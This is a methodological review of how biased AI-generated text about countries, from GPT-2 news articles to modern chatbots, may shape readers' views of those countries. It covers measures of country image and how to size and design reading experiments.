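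One of the two said that, after reading about Tunisia, they rated the Irish articles "probably a little higher" than they would have otherwise. But the student's example was an article rated 1 that might otherwise have received a 2, which is a lower rating because 1 is the negative end of the scale. The student may have misremembered the scale or misspoken. The quotation is good evidence that the order affected this student's ratings, but not of whether it raised or lowered them.

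The other student said that reading about Tunisia straight after Ireland made the events in Tunisia feel worse than they would have after twenty articles about Tunisia in a row. This student was describing a feeling, whereas the first student thought that a 1 or 2 meant something different for each country. If only the use of the scale changes, the student's opinion of Ireland may stay the same, but if the feeling changes, the reading order has affected how the student feels as well as the ratings.

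Contrast could also have affected the comparison between GPT-2 and the journalists. Each set mixed 30 articles from each source, so a dry report about a trade agreement may have seemed friendlier next to GPT-2's accounts of violence. The students might then have rated the journalists' articles higher than if they had read only journalism, which could explain part of the 0.7-point gap. The paper doesn't provide the data to check this.

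In ordinary use, a contrast effect would depend on what people ask a chatbot. A student who asks only about Tunisia has no article about Ireland to compare it with, but someone who asks for a comparison of ten holiday destinations gets the kind of sequence that these two readers found hard to ignore.

### Whether the articles shaped perceptions

Venkit and colleagues state their conclusions more strongly in some parts of the paper than in others. In the abstract, they refer to the "potential to shift a reader's perception of a country". In the introduction, they write that the texts "shaped readers' perceptions", and in the discussion, that the biases "did indeed create an impression" that influenced later ratings. The abstract's wording is defensible, but the other two describe a change in belief, which the study could not measure.

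Nobody recorded what the students thought of the countries before they started reading. The interviewer asked them to recall it after they had read 120 articles. One student said that Sudan was "probably a poor country with not a lot of resources". The student may have learned this from the articles or believed it for years. The paper uses the remark to support its claim that readers either had their beliefs confirmed or formed new ones, but the remark can't show which happened.

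The study also had no comparison group that read only journalists' articles, so nobody knows how much GPT-2's articles added to the effect of the news alone. If ten other students had read 60 pieces of journalism about Sierra Leone, some of them might also have been saddened by the country's situation. The journalists' articles about the worst-treated countries were more often negative than positive, and the students rated 39% of them 1 or 2.

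Every student read articles by both GPT-2 and journalists without knowing which was which, so even a single student's impressions can't be traced to GPT-2. The paper states that readers remembered GPT-2's stories best. It bases this partly on students' recall of military and violent themes, which were typical of GPT-2's articles about the worst-treated countries. The study included no memory test, so this is an inference about where the memories came from. The inference is weakest for Libya, because military and political words were also common in the journalists' articles about that country.

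The task was also unusual, because people who look up a country don't usually score 120 articles for hostility. Looking for hostility probably makes it more noticeable. Participants may also change their answers because they guess what a study is looking for, which is called a demand effect. The researchers kept their purpose from the students, but the students guessed anyway. One thought the aim was to detect hate speech about different countries. Another thought it was to assess how a set of news articles portrayed two countries, which was nearly right. Someone with such a theory might remember the violent articles better, or mention them more readily in an interview.

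The articles may still have affected readers. A person who reads 30 bleak stories about a little-known country will probably think of it as a bleaker place, at least for a while. The study makes this more plausible by showing how readers might experience such a change. But it doesn't establish how large any change was, how long it lasted, or whether a newspaper would have caused the same one.

### Noticing the theme but not the skew

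Two of the paper's findings seem to conflict. All the students noticed different themes in the articles about the best-treated and worst-treated countries, and the paper concludes that they were "perceptive of the nationality biases". But none of them could explicitly identify the skewed portrayal, or that some articles came from an AI model, until the interviewer raised it.

Readers can notice that articles about two countries differ without recognising that the coverage is distorted. Anyone who reads about Finnish culture and then about fighting in Sudan will see that the subjects are different. To recognise the distortion, the reader also needs some idea of what a fair set of articles about Sudan would contain. Without that, the natural explanation is that the countries themselves differ, which is partly true. The student who expected Libya to be violent had no reason to suspect that the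 articles overstated the violence.

Skewed text could be most effective when readers don't notice unfair selection. A reader might clearly remember that the articles about Tunisia were about terrorism, and treat this as a fact about Tunisia rather than about the articles. But the interviews don't show how common this is. The students weren't asked to look for unfair selection, so they may not have mentioned it simply because they were answering the questions they were given.

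### What people can report about themselves

Ten readers are enough for an interview study meant to find what kinds of reactions exist, but too few to show how common each reaction is. For example, one of the ten students formed no impression, but this doesn't mean that 10% of readers would form none. The paper usually refers to "some participants" without giving a number.

Interviews are good at bringing up things that no questionnaire would have asked about, such as whether a fatal accident made Ireland seem well run. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), in which a language model interviewed people about their political opinions, found that the conversations brought out considerations and reasoning that a thorough standard questionnaire had missed. This approach could make it affordable to interview hundreds of readers instead of ten. Researchers who used it to study views of Tunisia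 would have to make sure that the interviewing model did not slant the conversation.

People are much less reliable when they explain what influenced them. The classic evidence is from Nisbett and Wilson's *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (1977), which includes an experiment very close to the situation here. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full scene, while others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. All then rated the scene's emotional impact.

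Removing the descriptions made no detectable difference, less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the descriptions only afterwards predicted much the same effects. This suggests that the first group were using a common-sense theory about what makes a story sad rather than observing their own reactions.

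People also fail to notice real influences on their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was chosen almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. The two students who noticed the effect of reading about Ireland and Tunisia together were therefore unusually observant, and the other eight may have been affected in the same way without noticing.

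Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by contrast, people who chose between options such as homes to rent described their decision process more accurately than outside observers could. But those people were weighing a few features laid out in front of them, which is easier than working out which of 120 articles changed one's idea of Sudan.

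*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson themselves distinguished what people think from why they think it, and accepted that people know their own emotions and evaluations better than observers do. So when a student reports feeling pity for Sudan, the pity is probably real. But when a student says that an article caused it, or that the articles had no effect, researchers should treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test.

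### GPT-2's bad prose

The students noticed that the GPT-2 text was poorly written. They complained about grammar mistakes and unrelated sentences, and several called the text nonsense. Some of these comments came after the interviewer had suggested that an AI might have written it, which would have made the faults easier to see, but some students had already said that passages were hard to follow.

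Current models write more coherently than GPT-2, so readers no longer get this warning. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, had 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland rate news excerpts written by journalists, by journalists with AI assistance, or by AI alone. Before learning the source, participants rated all three kinds similarly for credibility, readability and expertise. If incoherence made some of the students discount GPT-2's stories, a modern text with the same slant might influence them more.

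Text from a newer model usually won't have the same slant as GPT-2's. GPT-2's stories were also erratic. *Quite Good, but Not Enough* rescored them and found both very negative and very positive stories about almost every country, while ChatGPT's texts were much more uniform. Better prose should make a text more persuasive and a milder slant should make it less so, but the 2023 interviews don't show which matters more.

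The students also lacked a source cue, meaning information about who or what produced a text. Someone who asks a chatbot about Tunisia knows where the answer comes from, and may trust it more or less for that reason. The student who formed no impression because the texts were anonymous might have formed one from an answer by ChatGPT. GPT-2's stories sometimes gave false cues by citing the BBC in support of their claims.

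### Readers from the countries described

Later researchers have mostly recruited readers who know the place described in the text. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with nine people at an Indian academic institution and had another 15 comment on stories individually. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which were about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in the readers' own regions. Two of the researchers and an outside colleague labelled the comments independently, and the team then grouped 18 labels into seven kinds of error. Their conclusions are therefore easier to trace back to readers' comments than those of the GPT-2 study.

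Few of the errors were insults. One story praised Latur, a district in Maharashtra, for its agricultural prosperity, but a reader pointed out that it is prone to drought. Another described stalls selling chicken near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, which would offend visitors. Readers also objected to details that were true but overused, such as filter coffee in every South Indian home. One reader summed up the stories by saying, "I would say the writer is not from India".

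These readers noticed mistakes that the Pennsylvania students could not, partly because they knew the places and partly because the researchers had asked them to look for mistakes. In the next stage, 108 people from 71 places across India checked 540 stories by six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found errors in 88% of the stories, averaging 5.42 per story. Stories set in small towns had more errors than those set in big cities. Better models therefore still make these mistakes, although fiction usually includes more local detail than a factual answer does, which creates more chances for error.

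Insiders can also disagree with outsiders about which errors matter. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from several countries judged AI-generated images of their own country. Swiss participants found every image stereotypical but none demeaning. Ugandan participants more often found the images demeaning, perhaps because they showed only poor and rural scenes, even when the prompt asked for Kampala, the capital. The same distinction also applies to a chatbot's written answers. Clichés about cheese and poverty are both narrow, but only the one about poverty is likely to lower anyone's opinion of a country.

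Two studies with larger groups asked how users see ChatGPT's answers. One of them, *Myth, reality, or in between* (Wijewickrema, 2026), surveyed computing academics around the world and reports that most respondents perceived no geographical bias. But only 115 of about 5,500 people replied, and none were from North, West or Central Africa, the regions that include Tunisia, Libya and Sierra Leone, three of the countries that GPT-2 treated worst.

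In *ChatGPT in Political Education*, Song (2025) had 207 students in eastern China and five teachers of international politics read ChatGPT's answers about cooperation on AI between China and its South-East Asian neighbours. The students mostly trusted the answers, and the word "comprehensive" contributed most to their positive comments. The teachers found the answers shallow and possibly ideologically biased. Their expertise may explain the difference, but they also had far more opportunity to raise doubts, because they were interviewed for 40 minutes while the students filled in a questionnaire.

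People who know a country well are the best judges of what a text gets wrong, but they are poor subjects for measuring changes in belief, because a chatbot is unlikely to change what someone from Latur thinks about rainfall there. Those who have never heard of the place are the ones whose beliefs might change. If an interviewer asked them whether anything in the story seemed wrong, they would probably say no. The interviewer would have to ask about farming in Latur to find out that they now believed its harvests were good.

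## Choosing measures of what readers know and feel about a country

The effects a study can detect depend on its questions. A reader may come to believe that the Indian district of Latur has good harvests without feeling any differently about India. A questionnaire that measures only how much readers like India would miss this change in belief.

Different perceptions of a place can predict different outcomes. *Northern Ireland's International Reputation*, an analysis of survey data by the region's statistics agency, NISRA, found that perceptions of natural beauty, Northern Ireland's best-known strength, predicted only its appeal to tourists. Perceptions of its exports predicted favourability. A text that convinced readers that the coast is beautiful might therefore make them want to visit without changing their favourability ratings.

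### Asking how much people like a country

The simplest measure is a favourability question, such as "How warmly do you feel towards Tunisia, from 0 to 100?" It takes seconds to answer and works for any country, so it suits large polls. Pew Research Center (2026), for instance, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries about their views of the United States.

Researchers can't tell from a single rating of a country what people had in mind when they gave it. One person may think of Tunisia's president and another of a waiter in Sousse. In early 2002, Glick, Fiske and colleagues asked 5,109 people in 11 countries, nearly all students, to rate either the American government or American citizens (*Anti-American Sentiment and America's Perceived Intent to Dominate*). On a scale from 1 to 5, students in England gave the citizens 3.37 for warmth and the government only 2.69, while students in South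 Korea gave both about 2.1. So if an article about Tunisian politics lowers Tunisia's favourability rating, readers may or may not think worse of Tunisians.

People also answer when they have no opinion, often by choosing the middle of the scale. A reader who has never thought about Tunisia might rate it 50 before reading a grim text and 40 afterwards. This reader has formed a first opinion, which may be much less firm than one held through years of news coverage. The consultancy Brand Finance, whose index covers 193 nations, asks respondents whether they are unaware of a country, aware of it or familiar with it. Experimenters could ask the same question and report results separately for people who knew almost nothing.

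### Breaking the image into parts

Longer questionnaires are meant to cover the whole country image. *Advancing the country image construct from a public relations perspective* (Buhmann and Ingenhoff, 2015) presents one developed at the University of Fribourg, which also runs the project on language models and country reputation. The questionnaire has 12 questions on how well a country functions (its economy, government and schools), five on its ethics (such as civil rights and respect for other nations), four on its culture and scenery, and three on feelings such as sympathy and fascination. Ingenhoff later treated culture and nature as separate categories.

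Buhmann and Ingenhoff tested the questionnaire on 208 students at a Swiss university, who rated the United States. Beliefs explained 53% of the variation in the students' feelings, and beliefs about culture and scenery were most strongly linked to those feelings. In a similar analysis of Switzerland's image, described in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Measuring Country Image*, beliefs explained over 80%. In both analyses, the researchers assumed that beliefs produce feelings. But students who already liked America might have rated its food more highly for that reason, and a survey at one point in time can't rule this out.

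Psychologists usually write several questions about the same trait and drop any whose answers don't correlate with the rest. Buhmann and Ingenhoff argue against doing this for beliefs about a country, because those beliefs can vary independently. For example, someone can admire Tunisia's Roman ruins and think its economy is weak. Researchers should therefore report the ratings for each belief separately. If a text lowers ratings of political stability by one point and raises ratings of history by one point, the average of the two stays the same even though both ratings changed.

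Reporting every question separately also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, 24 questions would produce about one false positive on average (24 × 0.05 = 1.2) even if the text had no effect. Researchers can limit this by choosing a few main questions before they collect data.

The best-known commercial measure is the Anholt Nation Brands Index. Each year, about 40,000 people in 20 countries rate 50 nations on 23 attributes, for example by saying from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that a country is rich in historic buildings. The published results are mostly ranks, which can be misleading because a country's rank also depends on what people think of 49 other nations. VisitBritain's *How the world views the UK* (2025) reports that the UK fell from fifth to sixth place in 2025 although its score rose. The Executive Office's *Nation Brands Index 2024* reports that Northern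 Ireland stayed 25th for favourability in 2024 although its score fell. An experiment about one country should therefore use scores.

The index also omits the countries for which skewed text may matter most. The 2025 list included only two African nations, Kenya and Namibia, and none of the five worst-treated countries in the GPT-2 interview study, one of which was Tunisia. Researchers studying the omitted countries can use the index's questions but will have no earlier results for comparison.

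### Rating a people's warmth and competence

Researchers can ask how friendly and how capable a country's people are, instead of asking about the country itself. These questions come from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that people judge a group by whether it means well (warmth) and whether it can act on its intentions (competence). Many groups score high on one and low on the other.

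In *Stereotype content model across cultures* (Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues, 2009), 755 students in seven European Union countries rated the 15 nations that then belonged to the EU. Thirteen of the 15 received significantly different scores for warmth and competence. Germany and the UK averaged 4.01 out of 5 for competence and 2.73 for warmth, while Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain averaged 3.13 for competence and 3.53 for warmth. Combining the two traits into one average would hide these nearly opposite stereotypes, because the first group would score 3.37 and the second 3.33.

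A text could therefore change a stereotype without changing overall liking. For example, an article that portrays Tunisians as generous but helpless might raise their warmth rating and lower their competence rating. Ratings can also differ on only one trait. In *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries*, a 2025 study of 12,339 people, participants rated Western Africans as less competent than their own nation but no more or less warm.

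Cuddy and colleagues asked students how EU citizens in general saw each country, and told them their personal beliefs were not of interest. This wording makes it easier to report an unflattering stereotype, but it measures whether students know the stereotype rather than whether they believe it. A student who has read three paragraphs about terrorism might conclude that other people think Tunisia is dangerous without thinking so themselves. To measure whether beliefs changed, researchers have to ask students what they personally think.

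### Questions with right answers

In a recall test, readers answer questions about facts in the text, such as "Which museum in Tunis did gunmen attack in 2015?" Karell and colleagues' history quiz was a recall test. Such tests show whether readers noticed and remembered a fact. But readers can remember a claim without believing it, or forget every detail and still have the impression that a country is violent.

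Open questions can also reveal distorted memories. *The Construction of Country Images and Stereotypes* (Ingenhoff, Segev and Chariatte, 2020) analysed a survey that asked 3,556 people in seven countries what news about Switzerland they could remember. Respondents in distant countries mentioned a terrorist attack, but the event was an attack on a train that was not terrorism. If the survey had used a multiple-choice question with "an attack on a train" as the right answer, these respondents would have seemed well informed.

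Asking readers to estimate numbers can test their beliefs about things the text may not mention. A researcher could ask, "Out of 100 adults in Tunisia, how many can read and write?" and compare the answers with official statistics. Wrong answers are common whatever people have read. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception 2024* (2025) reports that people guessed on average that immigrants make up 28% of prisoners in their country, when the true figure is 15%. Ipsos attributes such errors partly to weak maths skills and having no need to pay attention, as well as to the media and politics. People also tend to overestimate small percentages of almost anything. A wrong estimate is therefore poor evidence that a text influenced its readers, unless readers of a comparison text gave a different estimate.

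To score accuracy, researchers first subtract the true figure from each estimate. The result is the signed error, which shows whether a guess was too high or too low. Dropping the minus sign gives the absolute error, which shows only how far off it was. Suppose the true literacy rate is 80%. Two readers of a comparison text guess 70 and 90, and two readers of a skewed text guess 60 and 80:

| | Guesses | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
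|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison text | 70 and 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Skewed text | 60 and 80 | −10 | 10 |

The skewed text lowered the guesses by 10 points, but average accuracy stayed the same, because the lower guesses put one reader further from the truth and the other exactly on it. Researchers need to report both absolute and signed errors. Absolute errors alone would not show the shift, and signed errors alone would make the comparison group look perfectly informed, although both of its members were wrong.

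Counts, such as deaths in attacks, need a different scale. If nine people guess 10 deaths and one guesses 10,000, their average is 1,009, which is far from anyone's guess. Researchers can instead take the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the truth. A guess ten times too high scores +1 and a guess ten times too low scores −1, so one extreme guess has much less influence on the average.

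It also helps to ask how sure people are of their answers. Someone who says 60% and admits to guessing lacks information, while someone who is sure of that figure has a false belief that may be harder to correct.

### Measures that don't ask for a rating

Ratings require people to think in the researcher's categories. In a free association task, people instead say what comes to mind when they think of a country, and the researcher then sorts their answers into categories. This can reveal ideas that no questionnaire would have included. Ingenhoff and colleagues classified 12,465 such answers about Switzerland. Stereotypes such as chocolate and mountains made up 40% of answers from distant countries and 54% from neighbouring ones, even though people in the neighbouring countries remembered more Swiss news.

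An association with a country isn't necessarily a belief or a prejudice. Someone who writes "chocolate" for Switzerland isn't wrong about the country, and someone who writes "terrorism" for Tunisia a minute after reading about attacks there may just have the word in mind. Asking again a few days later would help to separate a fresh memory from a lasting association.

Ingenhoff and colleagues also examined 3,839 popular Google searches about Switzerland. Only 7% of searches from distant countries and 2% from neighbours involved stereotypes. People mostly searched for practical information, such as the weather and football. Searches therefore indicate what people want to find out, which can differ greatly from what they think. Search data are also reported as national totals, so researchers can't link a search to a text that someone read. In an experiment, researchers could instead ask participants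 to type the next question they would put to a chatbot.

#### Implicit association tests

An implicit association test measures how quickly people connect ideas. Participants sort words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, Tunisian place names share a key with words about danger, and Norwegian place names share the other with words about safety. In another round, the pairings are reversed. Researchers take faster sorting when Tunisia shares a key with danger as a sign that a person associates the two.

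The test is hard to fake, but its results are hard to interpret. The score compares Tunisia with Norway, so a change in someone's view of Norway could change it. Reaction times are noisy, and the same person may score differently on another day. A person can also associate Tunisia with danger because they know the stereotype, even if they reject it.

*Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates* (2025) found that an implicit association of White people with "American" and Asian people with "foreign" predicted anti-immigrant voting across American counties in 18 ballot initiatives. This is some evidence that the scores relate to real behavior. But a correlation across counties doesn't show that the individuals with the strongest associations voted that way, much less that changing someone's score with a text would change their vote.

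#### Endorsement experiments

An endorsement experiment measures views of a country indirectly, by asking people to rate a policy that the country is said to support. Researchers randomly tell some participants that Tunisia supports a policy, such as a shared digital customs system, and tell others that Portugal does. Participants then rate the policy from 0 to 100. Since the policy is identical, the difference in ratings between the groups reflects what people think of the two countries.

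To measure a belief shift, researchers have to compare how readers of each text rate a policy when one country supports it and when another does. Suppose readers of the comparison text rate the policy 60 with Tunisia's support and 64 with Portugal's, a difference of −4, while readers of the skewed text rate it 55 and 65, a difference of −10. The belief shift is then −10 − (−4) = −6 points.

People who don't want to admit that they dislike a country may still reveal it in this way, and they are less likely to guess the study's purpose. The disadvantage is that researchers need about four times as many participants to detect a shift of the same size, because splitting them into four groups instead of two doubles the uncertainty in the result.

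*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this design with four language models as the respondents. GPT-5 gave two policies an average of 80.5 with American support and 66.6 with Chinese support. The results illustrate two difficulties with the method, though they aren't evidence about human readers. First, the size of the gap can depend on the policy. Claude Sonnet rated a customs platform 8 points lower when China rather than the United States supported it, but the gap was about 27 points for a platform for reporting cyberattacks. Second, asking for reasons can change the ratings. When DeepSeek had to justify its ratings, its average for the policies with Chinese support fell from 84.8 to 61.5. Human participants might also change their ratings if they had to explain them.

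#### Behaviour

Researchers can also ask participants to act, for example by signing a petition, as a study of TikTok did, or by donating part of their payment to a Tunisian charity. Actions that take time or money are more convincing evidence than ratings, but they can be hard to interpret. A text about violence might lead readers to donate more out of pity while also making them think less of the country.

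Plans to visit are easier to ask about, but people can state them without committing to anything. They may also depend more on feelings than on knowledge. *Bridging the gap between country and destination image* (2015) found that feelings and symbolic associations predicted people's intentions to buy a country's products, travel there or do business with its companies better than factual beliefs did. Actual visits are a poor guide to what changed someone's mind, because people who already like a country are more likely to go there. This could help explain why people who had visited the UK gave it a Nation Brands Index score of 75.2, compared with 70.4 among all respondents.

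### Why the images of well-known countries barely move

The UK ranked between second and sixth in the Nation Brands Index every year from 2008 to 2025. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland Seen from Abroad* gives an even clearer example of stability. Switzerland won the Eurovision Song Contest in 2024 and hosted it in 2025, and both events received very positive coverage. In the survey a few months later, it ranked 18th for culture and sport, the same as its average over the previous 15 years.

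One likely reason is that people already have many impressions of such countries. As a rough model, suppose that someone's opinion is the average of all their impressions so far. If a person with 99 impressions of France averaging 70 out of 100 reads a text that leaves an impression of 20, the average falls to (99 × 70 + 20) / 100 = 69.5. If the same person has only four impressions of Tunisia, averaging 50, a text that also leaves an impression of 20 lowers the average to (4 × 50 + 20) / 5 = 44. Real opinions don't follow such a simple formula, but the example shows why researchers are more likely to detect an effect with a little-known country.

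Even a famous country's reputation can decline. The United States fell from first place in the index to tenth between 2016 and 2020, and was 14th in 2025. The Swiss report links this decline to Donald Trump's two presidencies, but warns that the index can't show what causes a change.

A stable overall image can also hide changes in individual beliefs. If readers lower their rating of one attribute by one point on a seven-point scale and leave the other 22 unchanged, a simple average of all 23 falls by only 0.04. The UK's rank for whether visitors would feel welcome varied between 10th and 20th while its overall rank hardly changed. Averaging across people can also hide changes within groups. From 2024 to 2025, the UK rose 12 places among Russians and fell seven among Turks, but dropped only one place overall.

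When a favourability score doesn't change, the text may have had no effect, or the measure may have missed the effect. Researchers can check this by including a text so extreme that it ought to change people's answers. For this reason, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a reading experiment about attitudes to AI, had an extra group read articles about severe, large-scale risks. If even such a text makes no difference, researchers should doubt the questions before concluding that the milder texts have no effect.

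### Six questions about Tunisia

Suppose one group reads an accurate but one-sided profile of Tunisia that is mostly about terrorism, and another reads a balanced profile. Only the one-sided profile names the Bardo museum. Neither mentions Tunisia's landscapes or gives last year's death toll from attacks. Both groups then answer six questions. The table shows how we would expect readers of the one-sided profile to answer, compared with the other group, in three simplified cases.

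| Question | Learned facts | Absorbed a stereotype | Repeated the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes to mind when you think of Tunisia? | Specific events, such as the museum attack | General labels, such as "violent people" | Gloomy words from the text |
| How warmly do you feel towards Tunisia (0–100)? | Higher, lower or the same | Lower | Lower |
| How friendly are most Tunisians (1–5)? | Same | Lower | Slightly lower |
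| How beautiful are Tunisia's landscapes (1–5)? | Same | Same | Slightly lower |
| How many people died in attacks there last year? | Same or more accurate | Too high | Same |
| Which museum did gunmen attack in 2015? | More correct answers | More or the same | More or the same |

Favourability ratings could fall in all three cases, so they can't distinguish between them. The questions about landscapes and deaths are more useful, since readers couldn't have copied the answers from the text. If readers rate the landscapes lower, the text's gloomy tone has probably affected their view of a subject it never mentioned. If they overestimate the deaths but still think the landscapes are beautiful, they have more likely formed a specific false belief about violence.

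Some readers will learn facts and absorb a stereotype at the same time, and a group's average can combine people who reacted in different ways. Researchers could check whether readers who overestimated the deaths also rated Tunisians as less friendly, but a correlation wouldn't show that the false estimate caused the low rating. ESRI's *The role of misperceptions in attitudes to immigration*, an Irish study that measured both factual beliefs and attitudes, explains that researchers would have to change the beliefs experimentally to establish cause.

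The museum question comes last because it mentions gunmen. If it came first, it would remind both groups of terrorism just before they said what Tunisia brought to mind.

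## Designing an experiment that can detect a shift

An experiment with too few readers can miss a shift in belief, even if its questions are good. The shifts are probably small. In Shu and colleagues' history experiment, the default AI summaries moved readers' opinions by d = 0.14, and a mildly slanted profile of Tunisia might move them no further. Experimenters therefore need to calculate the sample size before they settle the rest of the design.

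### How many readers

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula that works out as

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d².

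A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and adding 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. Because the effect size d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of readers needed.

| Shift to detect (d) | Readers per group | With a prior measure correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 200 | 102 |
| 0.14 | 800 | 408 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 3,199 |

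The last column applies if researchers also ask the main question before the reading, which is explained below.

Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter and treating published effects as upper limits, because small studies reach significance mostly when they overestimate the effect. For example, if the true shift is 0.14 standard deviations, a study with 50 readers per group has about an 11% chance of a significant result. The measured shift would have to be at least 0.39 to be significant, which is almost three times the true shift.

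### Familiar or obscure countries

A text is more likely to shift readers' views of a country they know little about, such as Tunisia, than of a familiar one. Such a shift is also more worrying, because some readers will never read anything else about the country. But these readers may give different answers a week later, regardless of what they read.

A familiar country such as France is a harder test. If a text shifts views of France, it would probably shift views of less familiar countries too, but a null result for France is only weak evidence that views of Tunisia wouldn't shift. The safest choice is to use several little-known countries and randomly assign each reader to one, because a study of Tunisia alone can't show whether the result depends on something particular to Tunisia, such as its beach resorts. However, getting a reliable answer for each of four countries takes four times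 as many readers as getting one for a single country.

### The comparison text and the strength of the slant

*Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive control groups, which get no information, from active ones, which get different information. Comparing readers of the skewed text with a passive group would mix the effect of the skew with the effect of reading about Tunisia at all. Using an active group that reads another text about Tunisia removes most of this problem.

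What the comparison group should read depends on what the researchers want to know. Using an encyclopedia entry or a news article shows whether people would be better off with those sources than with the chatbot. But such a text also differs from a chatbot's answer in length, style and number of facts, any of which could cause the shift in readers' beliefs. Researchers can isolate the effect of the skew much better by rewriting the chatbot's answer to cover a fair range of subjects at the same length and in the same tone. Specialists on the country can decide what range is fair.

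The main group should read the model's default answer, because with a deliberately slanted version the study would measure the effect of prompted bias. To check that the study can detect a shift at all, a small third group can read a very hostile profile of Tunisia.

### One text or many

If every reader in a group sees the same chatbot answer, a single vivid sentence in it, such as one about a beach massacre, could cause the whole shift in their beliefs, and the researchers would mistake this for an effect of the model's usual slant. Adding readers doesn't help, because they would all read the same sentence.

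The solution is to use many texts, but readers of the same text tend to give slightly similar answers. The within-text correlation measures this similarity. Naqvi and colleagues correct for the same effect among students in a classroom by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ICC is the correlation within it. With 20 texts per group, 40 readers for each text and a correlation of 0.02, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78. The group's 800 readers then count as 800 / 1.78, or about 449, independent readers.

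| Texts per group | Readers per text | What 800 readers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 47 |
| 5 | 160 | 191 |
| 20 | 40 | 449 |
| 80 | 10 | 678 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 |

These figures apply to conclusions about the model's answers in general. For a conclusion about one particular text, 800 readers still count as 800 independent readers. Even with a correlation of only 0.02, matching the precision of 800 independent readers would take 3,920 readers per group with 20 texts, or 980 with 80 texts. Generating another answer costs almost nothing, while recruiting another reader costs more, so it makes sense to use many texts.

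Methodologists disagree about how many texts, images or scenarios an experiment needs. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues in its abstract that researchers should sample these materials by the same criteria as participants. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them carefully and check whether they all produce the effect. Both approaches are reasonable, but for different questions. A few carefully matched texts are enough to study why terrorism-heavy text changes beliefs, but researchers need a random sample of a model's answers to learn how those answers typically affect readers.

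Simonsohn also recommends plotting the result for each text separately, which is worth doing either way. He reanalysed an experiment in which 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, students chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual partners, in different directions. One was chosen 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an expansive one. Similarly, the average effect of 80 profiles of Tunisia could be near zero even if some lower readers' opinions and others raise them. If the result for one text is far from the rest, researchers should read that text and report the overall result with and without it.

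This kind of plot needs several readers per text, which is a reason not to go all the way to one text per reader.

### Reading, watching or chatting

Reading gives researchers the most control, because they know exactly what each person saw. In a conversation, people ask their own questions, so someone who fears terrorism will ask about it and get more of it. That is closer to how people use chatbots, but the answers then depend partly on the readers' existing beliefs. Researchers can still compare randomly assigned groups that talk to differently instructed models. They just can't tell which part of the conversation caused a shift. Reading is the better choice for a first study. (Researchers of foreign media have a related method, in which people choose what to watch.)

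The text also has to be long enough. Experiments in international relations often use vignettes, which are short descriptions of an invented situation. In *Treatment format and external validity in international relations experiments*, Kreps and Roblin (2019) set out the case for vignettes, which isolate the key facts without overloading people, and for mock news stories, which are closer to what people read.

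*Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared four formats: a short vignette, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and an AI-generated video. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to have the strongest effect on emotions and policy preferences. All three longer formats outperformed the vignette on every measure except attentiveness. A longer text can include more detail, so the added detail may explain some of this advantage.

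In a study of chatbots, a full-length answer is both realistic and likely to have more effect than a two-sentence summary, and there is little reason to pay for video.

### Asking before as well as after

People's views of Tunisia vary widely before they read anything, which makes a small shift hard to detect. If researchers also ask the main question before the reading, they can subtract from each later answer the part that the earlier one predicts. This adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two answers (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*). With a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 0.51, so a study that would have needed 800 readers per group needs about 408.

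The correlation may be lower than 0.7. Walters and colleagues found an average of 0.50 across 20 health trials, which would reduce 800 only to 600. But those patients gave their two sets of answers between a week and two years apart, and answers given a few minutes apart should agree more closely.

The more serious worry is that the first question changes how people respond to the text, because they may try to be consistent or guess what the study is about. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no sign of such a bias in six experiments. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found one in a much larger test of 13,163 American adults. Asking beforehand shrank effects by about 20% on average. It also cut the standard error by 31%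 to 48% in the experiments that compared separate groups, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.85 between answers before and after reading.

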